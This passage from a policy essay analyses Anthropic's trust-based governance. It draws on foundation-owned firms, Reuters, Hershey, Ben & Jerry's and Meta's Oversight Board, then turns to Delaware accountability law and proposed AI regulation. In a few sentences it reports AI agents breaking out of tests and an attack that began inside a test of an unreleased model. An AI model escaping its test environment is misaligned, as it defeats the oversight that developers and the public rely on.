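An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business, usually because the founder gave it the shares late in life. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk. Most foundation boards choose their own members, as Anthropic's trustees do. Directors get a fixed fee and no shares, and the Danish regulator can replace them only for gross violations, not for running the company badly. Carlsberg is unusual because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints its foundation's whole board.

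Fama and Jensen's theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should do badly, since the people at the top lose no money when the company does. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) follows 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compares them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for the others, so the paper also compares them separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

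| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at 30 that had gone by 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Executives leaving, per company per year | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The last row is misleading because foundation-owned companies have more executives who could leave. After adjusting for this and for size and profits, Thomsen and colleagues found about 0.07 fewer departures a year at foundation-owned companies. The gap with family-owned companies was less than half as large. It also disappeared after a year of losses, which suggests that foundation boards do not protect executives regardless of performance. This pattern was not clear among large companies, however. *The Governance of Industrial Foundations Executive and Director Turnover* (2023) found that directors of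 foundation-owned companies also leave less often.

Hansmann and Thomsen report that Danish foundation-owned companies have been about as profitable as others. They warn that the comparison may favor the foundation-owned companies, because foreign buyers often take over the most profitable of the others, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and the data.

Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2025) found a clearer advantage in a worldwide sample of 296 listed companies, matching foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry. Between 2001 and 2020, the foundation-owned companies' yearly return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, among others, helped fund the research. The result is still useful evidence, but it would be more convincing if researchers without such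 funding replicated it.

### What selection does to these results

A founder typically hands over a company about 30 years after starting it, so a company that fails in its first decade never becomes foundation-owned. Suppose 100 companies start in the same year and 60 fail before they are 30. Foundations take over 10 of the 40 survivors, and half of the survivors fail by age 60, whoever owns them. Five of the 10 foundation-owned companies (50%) would reach 60, compared with 15 of the other 90 (17%). Foundation ownership would appear to triple the survival rate even though it had no effect.

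Thomsen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by checking results after the first 30 years, and foundation-owned companies still did much better. But founders also choose which companies to give away, and presumably pick strong ones that suit patient owners. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and no founder could predict profits that far ahead. That is a fair point, but the average leaves out foundations that had already sold their companies or gone bankrupt. Thomsen and colleagues concluded that the law should allow foundation ownership but not require it.

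A bigger limitation in applying these studies to Anthropic's trust is that they mostly measure profit and survival. A Danish foundation's charter usually requires it to preserve the company, so a board fulfills the charter by keeping the company alive and profitable. Anthropic's trustees, however, may have to delay a profitable product. The most relevant finding, from earlier work by Schröder and Thomsen, is that foundation-owned companies scored better on environmental and social measures, but a company can improve those scores without letting a competitor overtake it.

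Recent events at Novo Nordisk show how much power a foundation can have over a company, and that it tends to use that power for commercial ends. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three quarters of the company's votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted to replace directors faster and more thoroughly than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company's board. Within weeks, the foundation's leaders, who had no shares of their own, had replaced most of the company's independent directors to make it more competitive.

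Hansmann and Thomsen also compared 110 foundation-owned companies with one another. Companies performed better when their foundations were set up to make directors think like owners. One possible reason is that managers find it harder to win over a board that keeps some distance from them. Anthropic's trustees have this distance, unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Hansmann and Thomsen preferred the explanation that directors come to see themselves as stand-ins for the founder. The Danish founders are mostly long dead, so their foundations can interpret their wishes without being contradicted by them, but Anthropic's founders still run the company and can state their own wishes.

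Listing a company on the stock market may also weaken its foundation's influence. Schröder and Thomsen found that listed foundation-owned companies had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than private ones and invested less. They suggest that outside shareholders push for quick profits. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote, so outside shareholders have less power to do this, but its employees and executives still watch the share price.

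### Founders who keep the votes

A founder who wants lasting control can keep supervoting shares instead of creating a foundation. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that only one of the 71 American companies that listed in 1980 had several share classes. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that the proportion with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Ritter's figure for 2025 is higher, at 41%, partly because Adams and Ferreira excluded some types of company. The recent increase is concentrated in founder-led technology companies.

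Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives stay longer at companies with unequal votes, although critics expect the founders of such companies to stay too long. They also describe a theory in which unequal votes make it easier to replace a weak leader, because a buyer needs only a small block of shares with extra votes. The buyer therefore spends less, and the seller has less room to hold out for a high price. This requires a controller who is willing to sell, but Anthropic's founders have designed their voting arrangement to keep control themselves.

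Adams and Ferreira reviewed decades of research and still consider the effect of unequal voting rights on a company's value unsettled. The evidence on whether the benefit of a founder's influence fades comes from foundation-owned companies and is contradictory. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) cites a 1999 study in which Thomsen found that these companies became less profitable over time, perhaps because the founder's legacy was wearing off. Schröder and Thomsen found no sustained decline in their newer and wider sample. Neither result establishes how long a living founder should keep a majority, a question that Anthropic's Class F share leaves open.

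### Blocking a buyer

In 1941 the owners of the news agency Reuters agreed that no single interest should control it and that its news should be free from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a group of trustees a special Founders Share to protect these principles. If anyone acquires 15% or more of the voting shares without the trustees' approval, the Founders Share gains enough votes to cancel out that shareholder's votes (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2018).

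The trustees used this threat against Rupert Murdoch, a newspaper owner and Reuters director whose stake had passed 15%. They told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen told this story in The Baron's *Principles and power* while he chaired the trustees, and he had heard it from his predecessor.

In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson proposed to buy Reuters, which would give the Thomson family a majority of the combined group. The first principle ruled this out, but the trustees agreed to the deal. Ellemann-Jensen said that Reuters no longer had enough resources to remain a leading news agency, as another principle required, and that it would have continued "down the drain" if the trustees had refused. According to The Baron's *The Trust Principles*, the chairman at the time said that the future of Reuters took precedence over the principles.

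In return, the family's investment company, Woodbridge, promised to use its votes to support the principles. The trustees cannot use their extra votes against Woodbridge while the family controls it and its stake stays above 35%. Woodbridge now holds about 68% of the shares, based on the figures in its *Schedule 13D* (2026). The trustees bargained again in 2018, when Thomson Reuters sold most of its financial data business. They supported the sale and gained the right to block any future sale of the news agency.

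Accepting the Thomson offer may well have been right, since a bankrupt news agency has no independence to protect. But while the trustees have used their veto against an unwelcome shareholder, they gave way when the company needed money and its managers wanted the deal. The trustees have less influence over day-to-day management. Ellemann-Jensen said they lacked the powers to get "strong and tough" with executives, according to The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014).

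Milton Hershey left control of his American chocolate company, Hershey, to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. In July 2002 the trustees themselves announced that they would look for a buyer, so that the school's money would not depend on one company. People in the town of Hershey feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale, and a judge temporarily blocked it. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

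The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Jonathan Klick estimated in 2008 that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including hundreds of millions for the trust. Hansmann and Thomsen object that this estimate rests on share prices around a single event, and that Hershey beat its industry's average over the surrounding four years. Even if the sale was a bad idea, the intervention mainly protected the town. The school's pupils, whom the trust existed to benefit, might have been better off with the money. An outside official can overrule trustees quickly, but may do so to please voters rather than to help the trust's beneficiaries.

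### Guarding a mission inside someone else's company

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and mostly choose its own members. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board. The agreement didn't say exactly where the mission ended and operations began.

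The two sides clashed over this in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. In 2022 Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling there. The board sued, failed to get an emergency order blocking the deal, and then settled. It sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking publicly about Gaza, and later also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive for supporting the mission.

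In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new listed company, Magnum, which inherited the dispute. Magnum promptly introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on service. It said the chair, Anuradha Mittal, was no longer eligible, and two other long-serving members also lost their seats. Mittal accused the owner of trying to discredit her. The board had won attention for its causes, but the owner changed its membership while it was suing over its independence.

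Fried and Reiter, who warn about guardians whom investors can't remove, named their paper on AI governance after this case. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits over a decision it had not wanted. But the dispute also shows the opposite danger, that an owner who controls the money and staff could work around such a board.

Meta's Oversight Board has the narrower job of reviewing Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board and in 2019 put $130 million into a separate trust so that it could not punish the board by cutting off its funding. Meta picked the first chairs, who helped it choose the other early members. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can only make recommendations on wider policy.

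In its best-known case, in May 2021, the board upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but criticised Meta for making it indefinite. Meta then set a two-year limit. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first putting the changes to the board. The board later said Meta had acted hastily. It could say so safely because it was funded separately, but it had no power to delay the changes.

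| Guardians | Who appoints them | What they can block | Who can overrule them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters trustees | The trustees, on the advice of a committee that includes two European human rights judges | Large unapproved shareholdings; a sale of the news agency | No one directly, but their extra votes do not currently apply to the Thomson family |
| Hershey trustees | The trustees | A sale of control | A court, at the attorney general's request |
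| Ben & Jerry's board | Mostly the board itself | Threats to the social mission, by contract | The owner in practice, unless a court stops it |
| Oversight Board | Its trustees, after Meta helped to choose the first members | Decisions about particular posts | Meta, on all wider policy |

### Which guardians had influence

These four disputes are famous cases, not a representative sample, but in them the guardians did best when their power was a vote or a required signature. Murdoch had to sell because the trustees could have cancelled his votes, and Novo Nordisk's directors left because the foundation could outvote them. Ben & Jerry's board had a contract, so it had to persuade a judge after the owner had already acted. The trust's right to elect Anthropic's directors is also a vote, while its role in the company's safety policy is more like the Ben & Jerry's contract.

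A clear trigger, such as a shareholder owning 15% of a company, also helps because anyone can check it, while people can argue for years about whether a business decision harms a social mission. Anthropic's trustees have few triggers as clear as the 15% limit, since even the rule on "marginal risk" depends on a judgement by the company's own staff.

A company's need for money can weaken a trust's or foundation's control in ways that legal documents don't show. The Reuters trustees gave up their central principle when Reuters was short of money, and OpenAI's nonprofit board wanted to give up control of the business for similar reasons. Thomsen and colleagues note that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own profits. Frontier AI developers are very different, and a trustee who wanted to slow Anthropic's growth would have to consider whether the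 company could still pay for the computing power it has ordered.

Frontier AI models are also harder for trustees to inspect directly than the products in these cases. A Reuters trustee can read the news and judge whether it is biased, and a member of the Oversight Board can look at the disputed post. Anthropic's trustees have to rely on other people's tests of a model.

The guardians in these cases also had time to act. A judge could halt Hershey's sale for a few weeks at little risk to anyone, while the company kept operating. But if an AI system has already broken out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, trustees who meet a month later can only deal with the consequences.

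Finally, the losses in these disputes fell mostly on people connected to the company, such as shareholders, employees, customers and neighbours, while a frontier developer's failure could harm people who have no connection to it. Danish foundations have shown that people with no financial stake can oversee a large business competently for decades, but they were never responsible for preventing that kind of harm.

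## To whom do the trustees answer?

People with no financial stake in a company have less reason to put profit first, but they can still be careless, timid or too fond of the executives they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are accountable only if someone would notice such failings and could act on them. Accountability consists of a duty to explain decisions, a forum that can judge the explanation, and the power to impose consequences.

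On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI was safe and would stay under human control, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He is accountable for that promise to the board, which could ask him why he broke it and dismiss him if it found his reasons inadequate. It is less clear who would question the directors if they did nothing, or the trustees if they kept those directors on the board.

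### Those who gave the power and those it affects

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two views of who may hold powerful people to account. On the "delegation" view, those who entrusted them with power may do so, as shareholders may with directors. On the "participation" view, the people affected by their actions may. In a democracy these groups are largely the same, because citizens both elect the government and live under its laws.

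Anthropic's founders and early investors gave the trust its power, but the trust's decisions could affect almost anyone. Anthropic designed the trust to make directors accountable to someone besides ordinary shareholders. The trustees therefore stand in for the public when they judge directors, although the public has no way to judge the trustees.

Accountability is still possible. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, Keohane described eight kinds of accountability found in democratic societies, some of which involve no democratic procedure. Courts, professional peers and a critical press can hold people to account without an election. The table applies the three-part test to the people who share control of Anthropic.

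| | Whom they must explain themselves to | Who can judge them | Who can impose consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustees | No known duty to explain decisions publicly | Fellow trustees; a court, if someone with the right to sue does so | Fellow trustees, at the yearly election; founders and shareholders, by dissolving the trust |
| Directors elected by the trust | Shareholders, through required reports | The trustees; a court, if shareholders sue | The trustees, by removing them |
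| Other directors | Shareholders, through required reports | Founder LLC; a court, if shareholders sue | Founder LLC, through its majority of the general vote |
| Founders, as voters | No one | A court, mainly if they enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense | No one, for an ordinary vote |

The founders are the least accountable, at least when they vote. Amodei would remain part of their majority even if he were dismissed as chief executive.

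The trust has four seats on the board but does not fully control all of them. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of its four directors, and the founders are expected to control that committee. If the trustees wanted to replace the whole board and the committee refused to help, they could replace only three of its seven members. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also told the newspaper that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority.

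The most severe penalty the trustees face is dissolution of the trust, which NPR reports would take the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. If Founder LLC's special share counts in that vote, the co-founders would already have a majority. If only Class A shares count, they hold about 22% of the votes and would need more than a third of the remaining votes.

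The need for unanimity protects the trust, because a single founder could save it. But the trustees could lose their power even if they have done their job well. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. The people a bad release would harm, meanwhile, have no way to punish the trustees for lax oversight.

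### Who can sue the directors?

Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance profit, the stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, but states that they do not owe this duty to members of the public. If criminals used Claude to steal a hospital's records, the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance its interests against profit.

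Only shareholders can bring that claim, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Since 2% of Anthropic would cost more than $20 billion, the listing made such a suit far easier. At the closing price on the second day of trading, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. Shareholders can pool their holdings, so 225 people with 100 shares each would qualify.

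Even the trust seems unable to meet this test, because its single share carries no economic rights. The trustees could remove directors who ignored the public, but they would apparently need other shareholders to join them in suing to enforce the balancing duty.

A safety campaign could raise $2 million, buy shares and sue. To sue on the company's behalf, it would normally need to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision. It would probably still lose, because section 365 protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning shares does not by itself make a director's decision an interested one, so section 365 can still protect decisions by Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are both directors and large shareholders of Anthropic.

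A Delaware court issued its first written ruling on these duties on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a student lender, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted funding that would let two existing lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better offer. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such single goal and dismissed the case.

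Gadinis illustrated the difference to La Nación with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said the directors' duty to Twitter's shareholders would have required them to accept such a high offer even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company. Anthropic's directors could turn down a reckless buyer at any price and delay a profitable model without much fear of losing in court.

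But the law protects a hasty release almost as well, provided the directors informed themselves first. MPower's shareholders complained about money and did not challenge how the committee had weighed other people's interests, so the court did not have to decide the minimum weight those interests must receive. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, presents the ruling as giving boards significant protection and flexibility. Amy Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust. The flexibility helps a conscientious board, but it also makes the balancing duty a poor way to discipline a negligent one.

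The strongest case against Anthropic's directors would probably be that they failed to find out something they should have known, such as that a model had escaped during testing. Even then, they might not have to pay damages. Unless a company's certificate provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so the clauses that companies commonly adopt to shield directors from damages would usually apply.

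### Who can sue the trustees?

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a neglectful trustee, so Delaware lets the trust agreement name an "enforcer" who can take the trustees to court. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a court appoints an enforcer if the agreement names none or the last one can no longer serve. People with a particular interest in the trust's purpose can normally ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a general public interest is not enough. The agreement can give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust.

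Anthropic's agreement lets the company and certain long-standing stockholders enforce it, but Morley and colleagues did not say how much equity those stockholders need or how long they must have held it. Delaware changed the statute in 2025, according to the bank Northern Trust's guide to the state's trusts, and Anthropic may also have revised the agreement since Morley and colleagues wrote.

The company's right to sue the trustees is partly circular, because its directors would ordinarily decide whether to sue, and the trustees chose most of those directors.

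Long-standing stockholders are more independent of the trustees, but they have a financial reason to use their right to sue selectively, because they could gain much more from suing trustees who had blocked a profitable release than from suing trustees who had let an unsafe one through. Either suit would be hard to win, since trustees have so much freedom in balancing the trust's aims. People who bought their first shares in November 2026 probably have to wait before they can join a group with this right.

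The statute gives no role to an attorney general. An agreement could perhaps name one to enforce it, but Morley and colleagues mentioned only the company and its stockholders. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a company's charter for abusing its powers, and any state can sue Anthropic for breaking that state's general laws, as California did to OpenAI in November. These powers address the company's conduct and don't give any official a regular way to ask whether the trustees are doing their job.

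### What attorneys general add at a charity

A charity has a similar problem, because it exists to benefit people who usually cannot sue its directors. State law therefore lets the attorney general act for them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can demand information from the OpenAI Foundation and go to court if they think its directors are misusing charitable assets. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, they used these powers to obtain safety conditions that no customer or member of the public could have demanded.

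In Grant and Keohane's terms, this supervision gives some of the people affected a say. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, so a Californian who thinks OpenAI is reckless can vote for a tougher attorney general. People in Kenya and Texas cannot, but no voter anywhere has even this indirect influence over Anthropic's trustees.

Officials can also yield to pressure. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, it would be no surprise to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify their agreement. The Hershey case showed that an official seeking higher office may care more about local voters than about a trust's purpose. Still, an attorney general who relaxes a condition has to defend that decision at the next election, while Anthropic's trustees might not have to answer to anyone if they quietly gave up a power.

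### What Anthropic must disclose

Now that Anthropic is a public company, it has to publish financial statements and describe the main risks to its business. Federal rules generally give it four business days to report that a director has joined or left the board, so outsiders should find out quickly if the trust removes one. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, Anthropic must describe the dispute and file any letter the director sent about it. A director who resigned over an unsafe release could therefore put the reasons on the public record.

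These rules do not cover a trustee who resigns for the same reason, unless the news matters enough to investors that it must be disclosed on other grounds. They also do not require the trustees to publish their minutes, their advice to management or the requests for information that Anthropic refused.

Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose more than the law requires after the listing, because many more people will ask it questions and it will want investors' trust. He is probably right, but investors mostly ask about things that might affect the share price. They have more reason to ask whether a safety dispute will delay the next model than whether the trustees should have made the delay longer.

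The trust agreement is the most important document that may still not be public. It was not public in early October, shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus. NDTV Profit and NPR described the trust's powers in their accounts of the filing, but did not establish whether Anthropic filed the agreement itself. There is strong reason to expect the agreement among the exhibits, because companies must file their material contracts and the documents that define shareholders' rights. If it is not there, outsiders have to rely on summaries by the company and its lawyers to learn who may sue the trustees and on what terms.

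Delaware also requires a public benefit corporation to report on its mission to shareholders at least every two years. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, then assesses the company's performance, and nobody outside the company has to check the result. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not know how to measure public benefit or even ask the right questions about it. The Delaware Code lets a company bind itself to publish the report and use an outside standard, so Anthropic could fix part of this problem without a new law.

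### Making the trustees more accountable

The more easily outsiders can punish trustees, the harder it is for trustees to make unpopular decisions. The most useful reforms therefore expose neglect by trustees without letting the company, investors or politicians dictate what the trustees decide.

*Published reasons.* If the trustees explained why they approved a safety report or chose a director, outsiders could compare their reasons with what happened later. Full minutes would reveal more, but if every remark were published, people might stop asking awkward questions and executives might stop volunteering bad news. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sensible protection against a lawsuit, but it could make minutes less informative by encouraging a standard paragraph in every set. The US Federal Reserve, which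 the trustee Ben Bernanke once led, publishes minutes after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. Anthropic's trustees could similarly publish short reasons promptly and a fuller record later, with dangerous technical details removed.

A scientific academy or a consumer organisation could nominate two of the five trustees, so that the trustees no longer chose all their own successors. These two would need longer terms, because otherwise their colleagues could vote them out after a year. They might also defer to whoever nominated them. A government would be a particularly risky nominator, because officials in a dispute like the Defense Department's with Anthropic would be tempted to choose compliant trustees. Having nominators with different interests would make it harder for any one of them to capture the trust.

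*Limits on later employment.* The waiting period that Cuéllar's move calls for should also cover Anthropic's main suppliers and competitors, since a trustee hoping for a job at Google might go easy on a deal that suits Google. But a very broad ban would do harm. It could have kept Paul Christiano out of the US government's AI Safety Institute, and it would put off younger experts who cannot afford to give up a year of work in their field. The trust should therefore pay them for the waiting period. This reform would reduce the trustees' independence only slightly, and the payments would be trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

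The trust should have its own budget and technical staff. Without their own experts, trustees may not know what information to ask Anthropic for. If the trust employed 20 engineers and researchers at a total cost of $1 million each per year, the annual bill of $20 million would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic should provide several years' funding in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. The funding should not be in Anthropic shares, because that would give the trust a reason to want a higher share price.

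More staff would give more people access to secrets, and executives might become less frank with them. The trust would also become more powerful, and the public still could not remove it. But trustees who can't understand the evidence can't use their independence well, so this is probably the most valuable of the four reforms. The trustees should also publish reasons for their decisions, because otherwise outsiders could not tell whether the extra expertise had changed anything.

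None of these changes would give someone outside Anthropic a legal right to make the trustees do their duty. The company could give that right to an independent enforcer named in the trust agreement, such as a retired judge with no ties to the company. Under the statute, an enforcer is a fiduciary unless the agreement provides otherwise, and so must use the role for the trust's purpose and not for personal ends. To protect the trustees' independence, the agreement could limit the enforcer to cases of neglect, conflicts of interest or breach of the trust's rules, and bar lawsuits over honest disagreements about how dangerous a model is.

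## Should governments make these decisions instead?

Voters can remove a government that handles AI badly, but they can't remove Anthropic's founders or trustees. This is the main reason to give governments some of the decisions that companies now make. Governments could do as little as require companies to publish safety plans or as much as take ownership of the companies, and each measure would transfer the right to make a different decision.

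### Disclosure and outside evaluators

Disclosure duties take the least control from companies. A developer still makes every decision, but it must tell the public or a regulator how it manages risks and what has gone wrong. *United States*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, lists four state laws on frontier AI. The table compares these laws with the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | What developers must do | Status in December 2026 |
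| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut's law | Give staff a way to report risks internally, and protect whistleblowers | Adopted |
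| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Document every model; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; fines became possible in August 2026 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but the developer decides what the framework says. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its 2023 promise to define its next safety level in advance, though it would have had to publish the change and its reasons. The European Commission can go further by requiring a developer to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it.

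The Trump administration has tried to discourage state laws like these. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports, and the bill later failed there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The U.S. Senate, however, had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

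Requiring outside evaluators gives them part of the job Fama and Jensen called monitoring. The company still decides whether to release a model, but the evaluators judge how well it manages the risks. What they may judge matters a lot, because an auditor who checks only compliance with a safety framework could pass a developer that perfectly follows a weak one.

At the federal level, this step is still voluntary. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. The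 consequences of missing the deadline are unclear.

### Approval before release and limits on growth

Requiring approval before release transfers the power of ratification to the government. The company proposes a release and a government agency accepts or rejects it, as drug regulators do with medicines. A weaker version lets the company go ahead unless the agency intervenes. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff, because models must wait for review under the first rule but can go on sale unchecked under the second.

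The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July, takes the weaker approach. It would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, it covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, a few days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

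Limits on capability growth apply earlier, to the decisions to train a stronger model and to let AI build its successor. For example, Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He has also proposed safety thresholds that developers must meet before advancing further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A company could still choose what to build within the limit, but it could no longer set its own pace.

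California may act before Congress does. In November its governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state authority to cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. His plan also includes emergency shutdown orders. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin calls the plan much stronger than anything a government had proposed before. It is not yet law, and the state legislature returns on 7 December.

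Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would take the decision to build such a system away from companies, but an official or a judge would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

### Public ownership and an international body

Under full public ownership, a government would choose a company's board and, through it, the chief executive, so officials would set the company's aims as well as its limits. The three main bills in Congress don't go nearly that far. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for a National AI Charter Act comes closer. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and would need it again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Its board would have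 to include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Investors would still own the company but could no longer choose its whole board.

Buying shares would give a government only limited control. When the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Even if a government bought every Class A share in Anthropic, the founders could outvote it, and it would have no say over the directors the trust elects. Real public control would probably require a law that changed who appoints the board.

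An international body would take these decisions away from governments as well as companies. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. One comparison is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but can't order a country to close one. It can report violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto action. A similar AI agency might therefore expose cheating by either country but could hardly punish it.

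*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the United States could first slow its own companies and then seek an international agreement. It argues that this would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. This is a good answer to the worry that any American limit hands the lead to China, but it becomes less convincing as Chinese companies catch up and depend less on American work.

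### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three comprehensive proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
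| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Stage | Introduced in July; revised in November | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
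| Release of a model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Needs approval first | Model must meet government standards; the government can block it |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | The government can require them |

The original version of Trahan's bill, co-written with Republican Jay Obernolte, would have barred states from imposing their own new duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. In November, Trahan changed the bill to let states keep stronger laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

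The July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), is still the clearest guide to how a blocking power might work. Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or a loss of control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless Commerce renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

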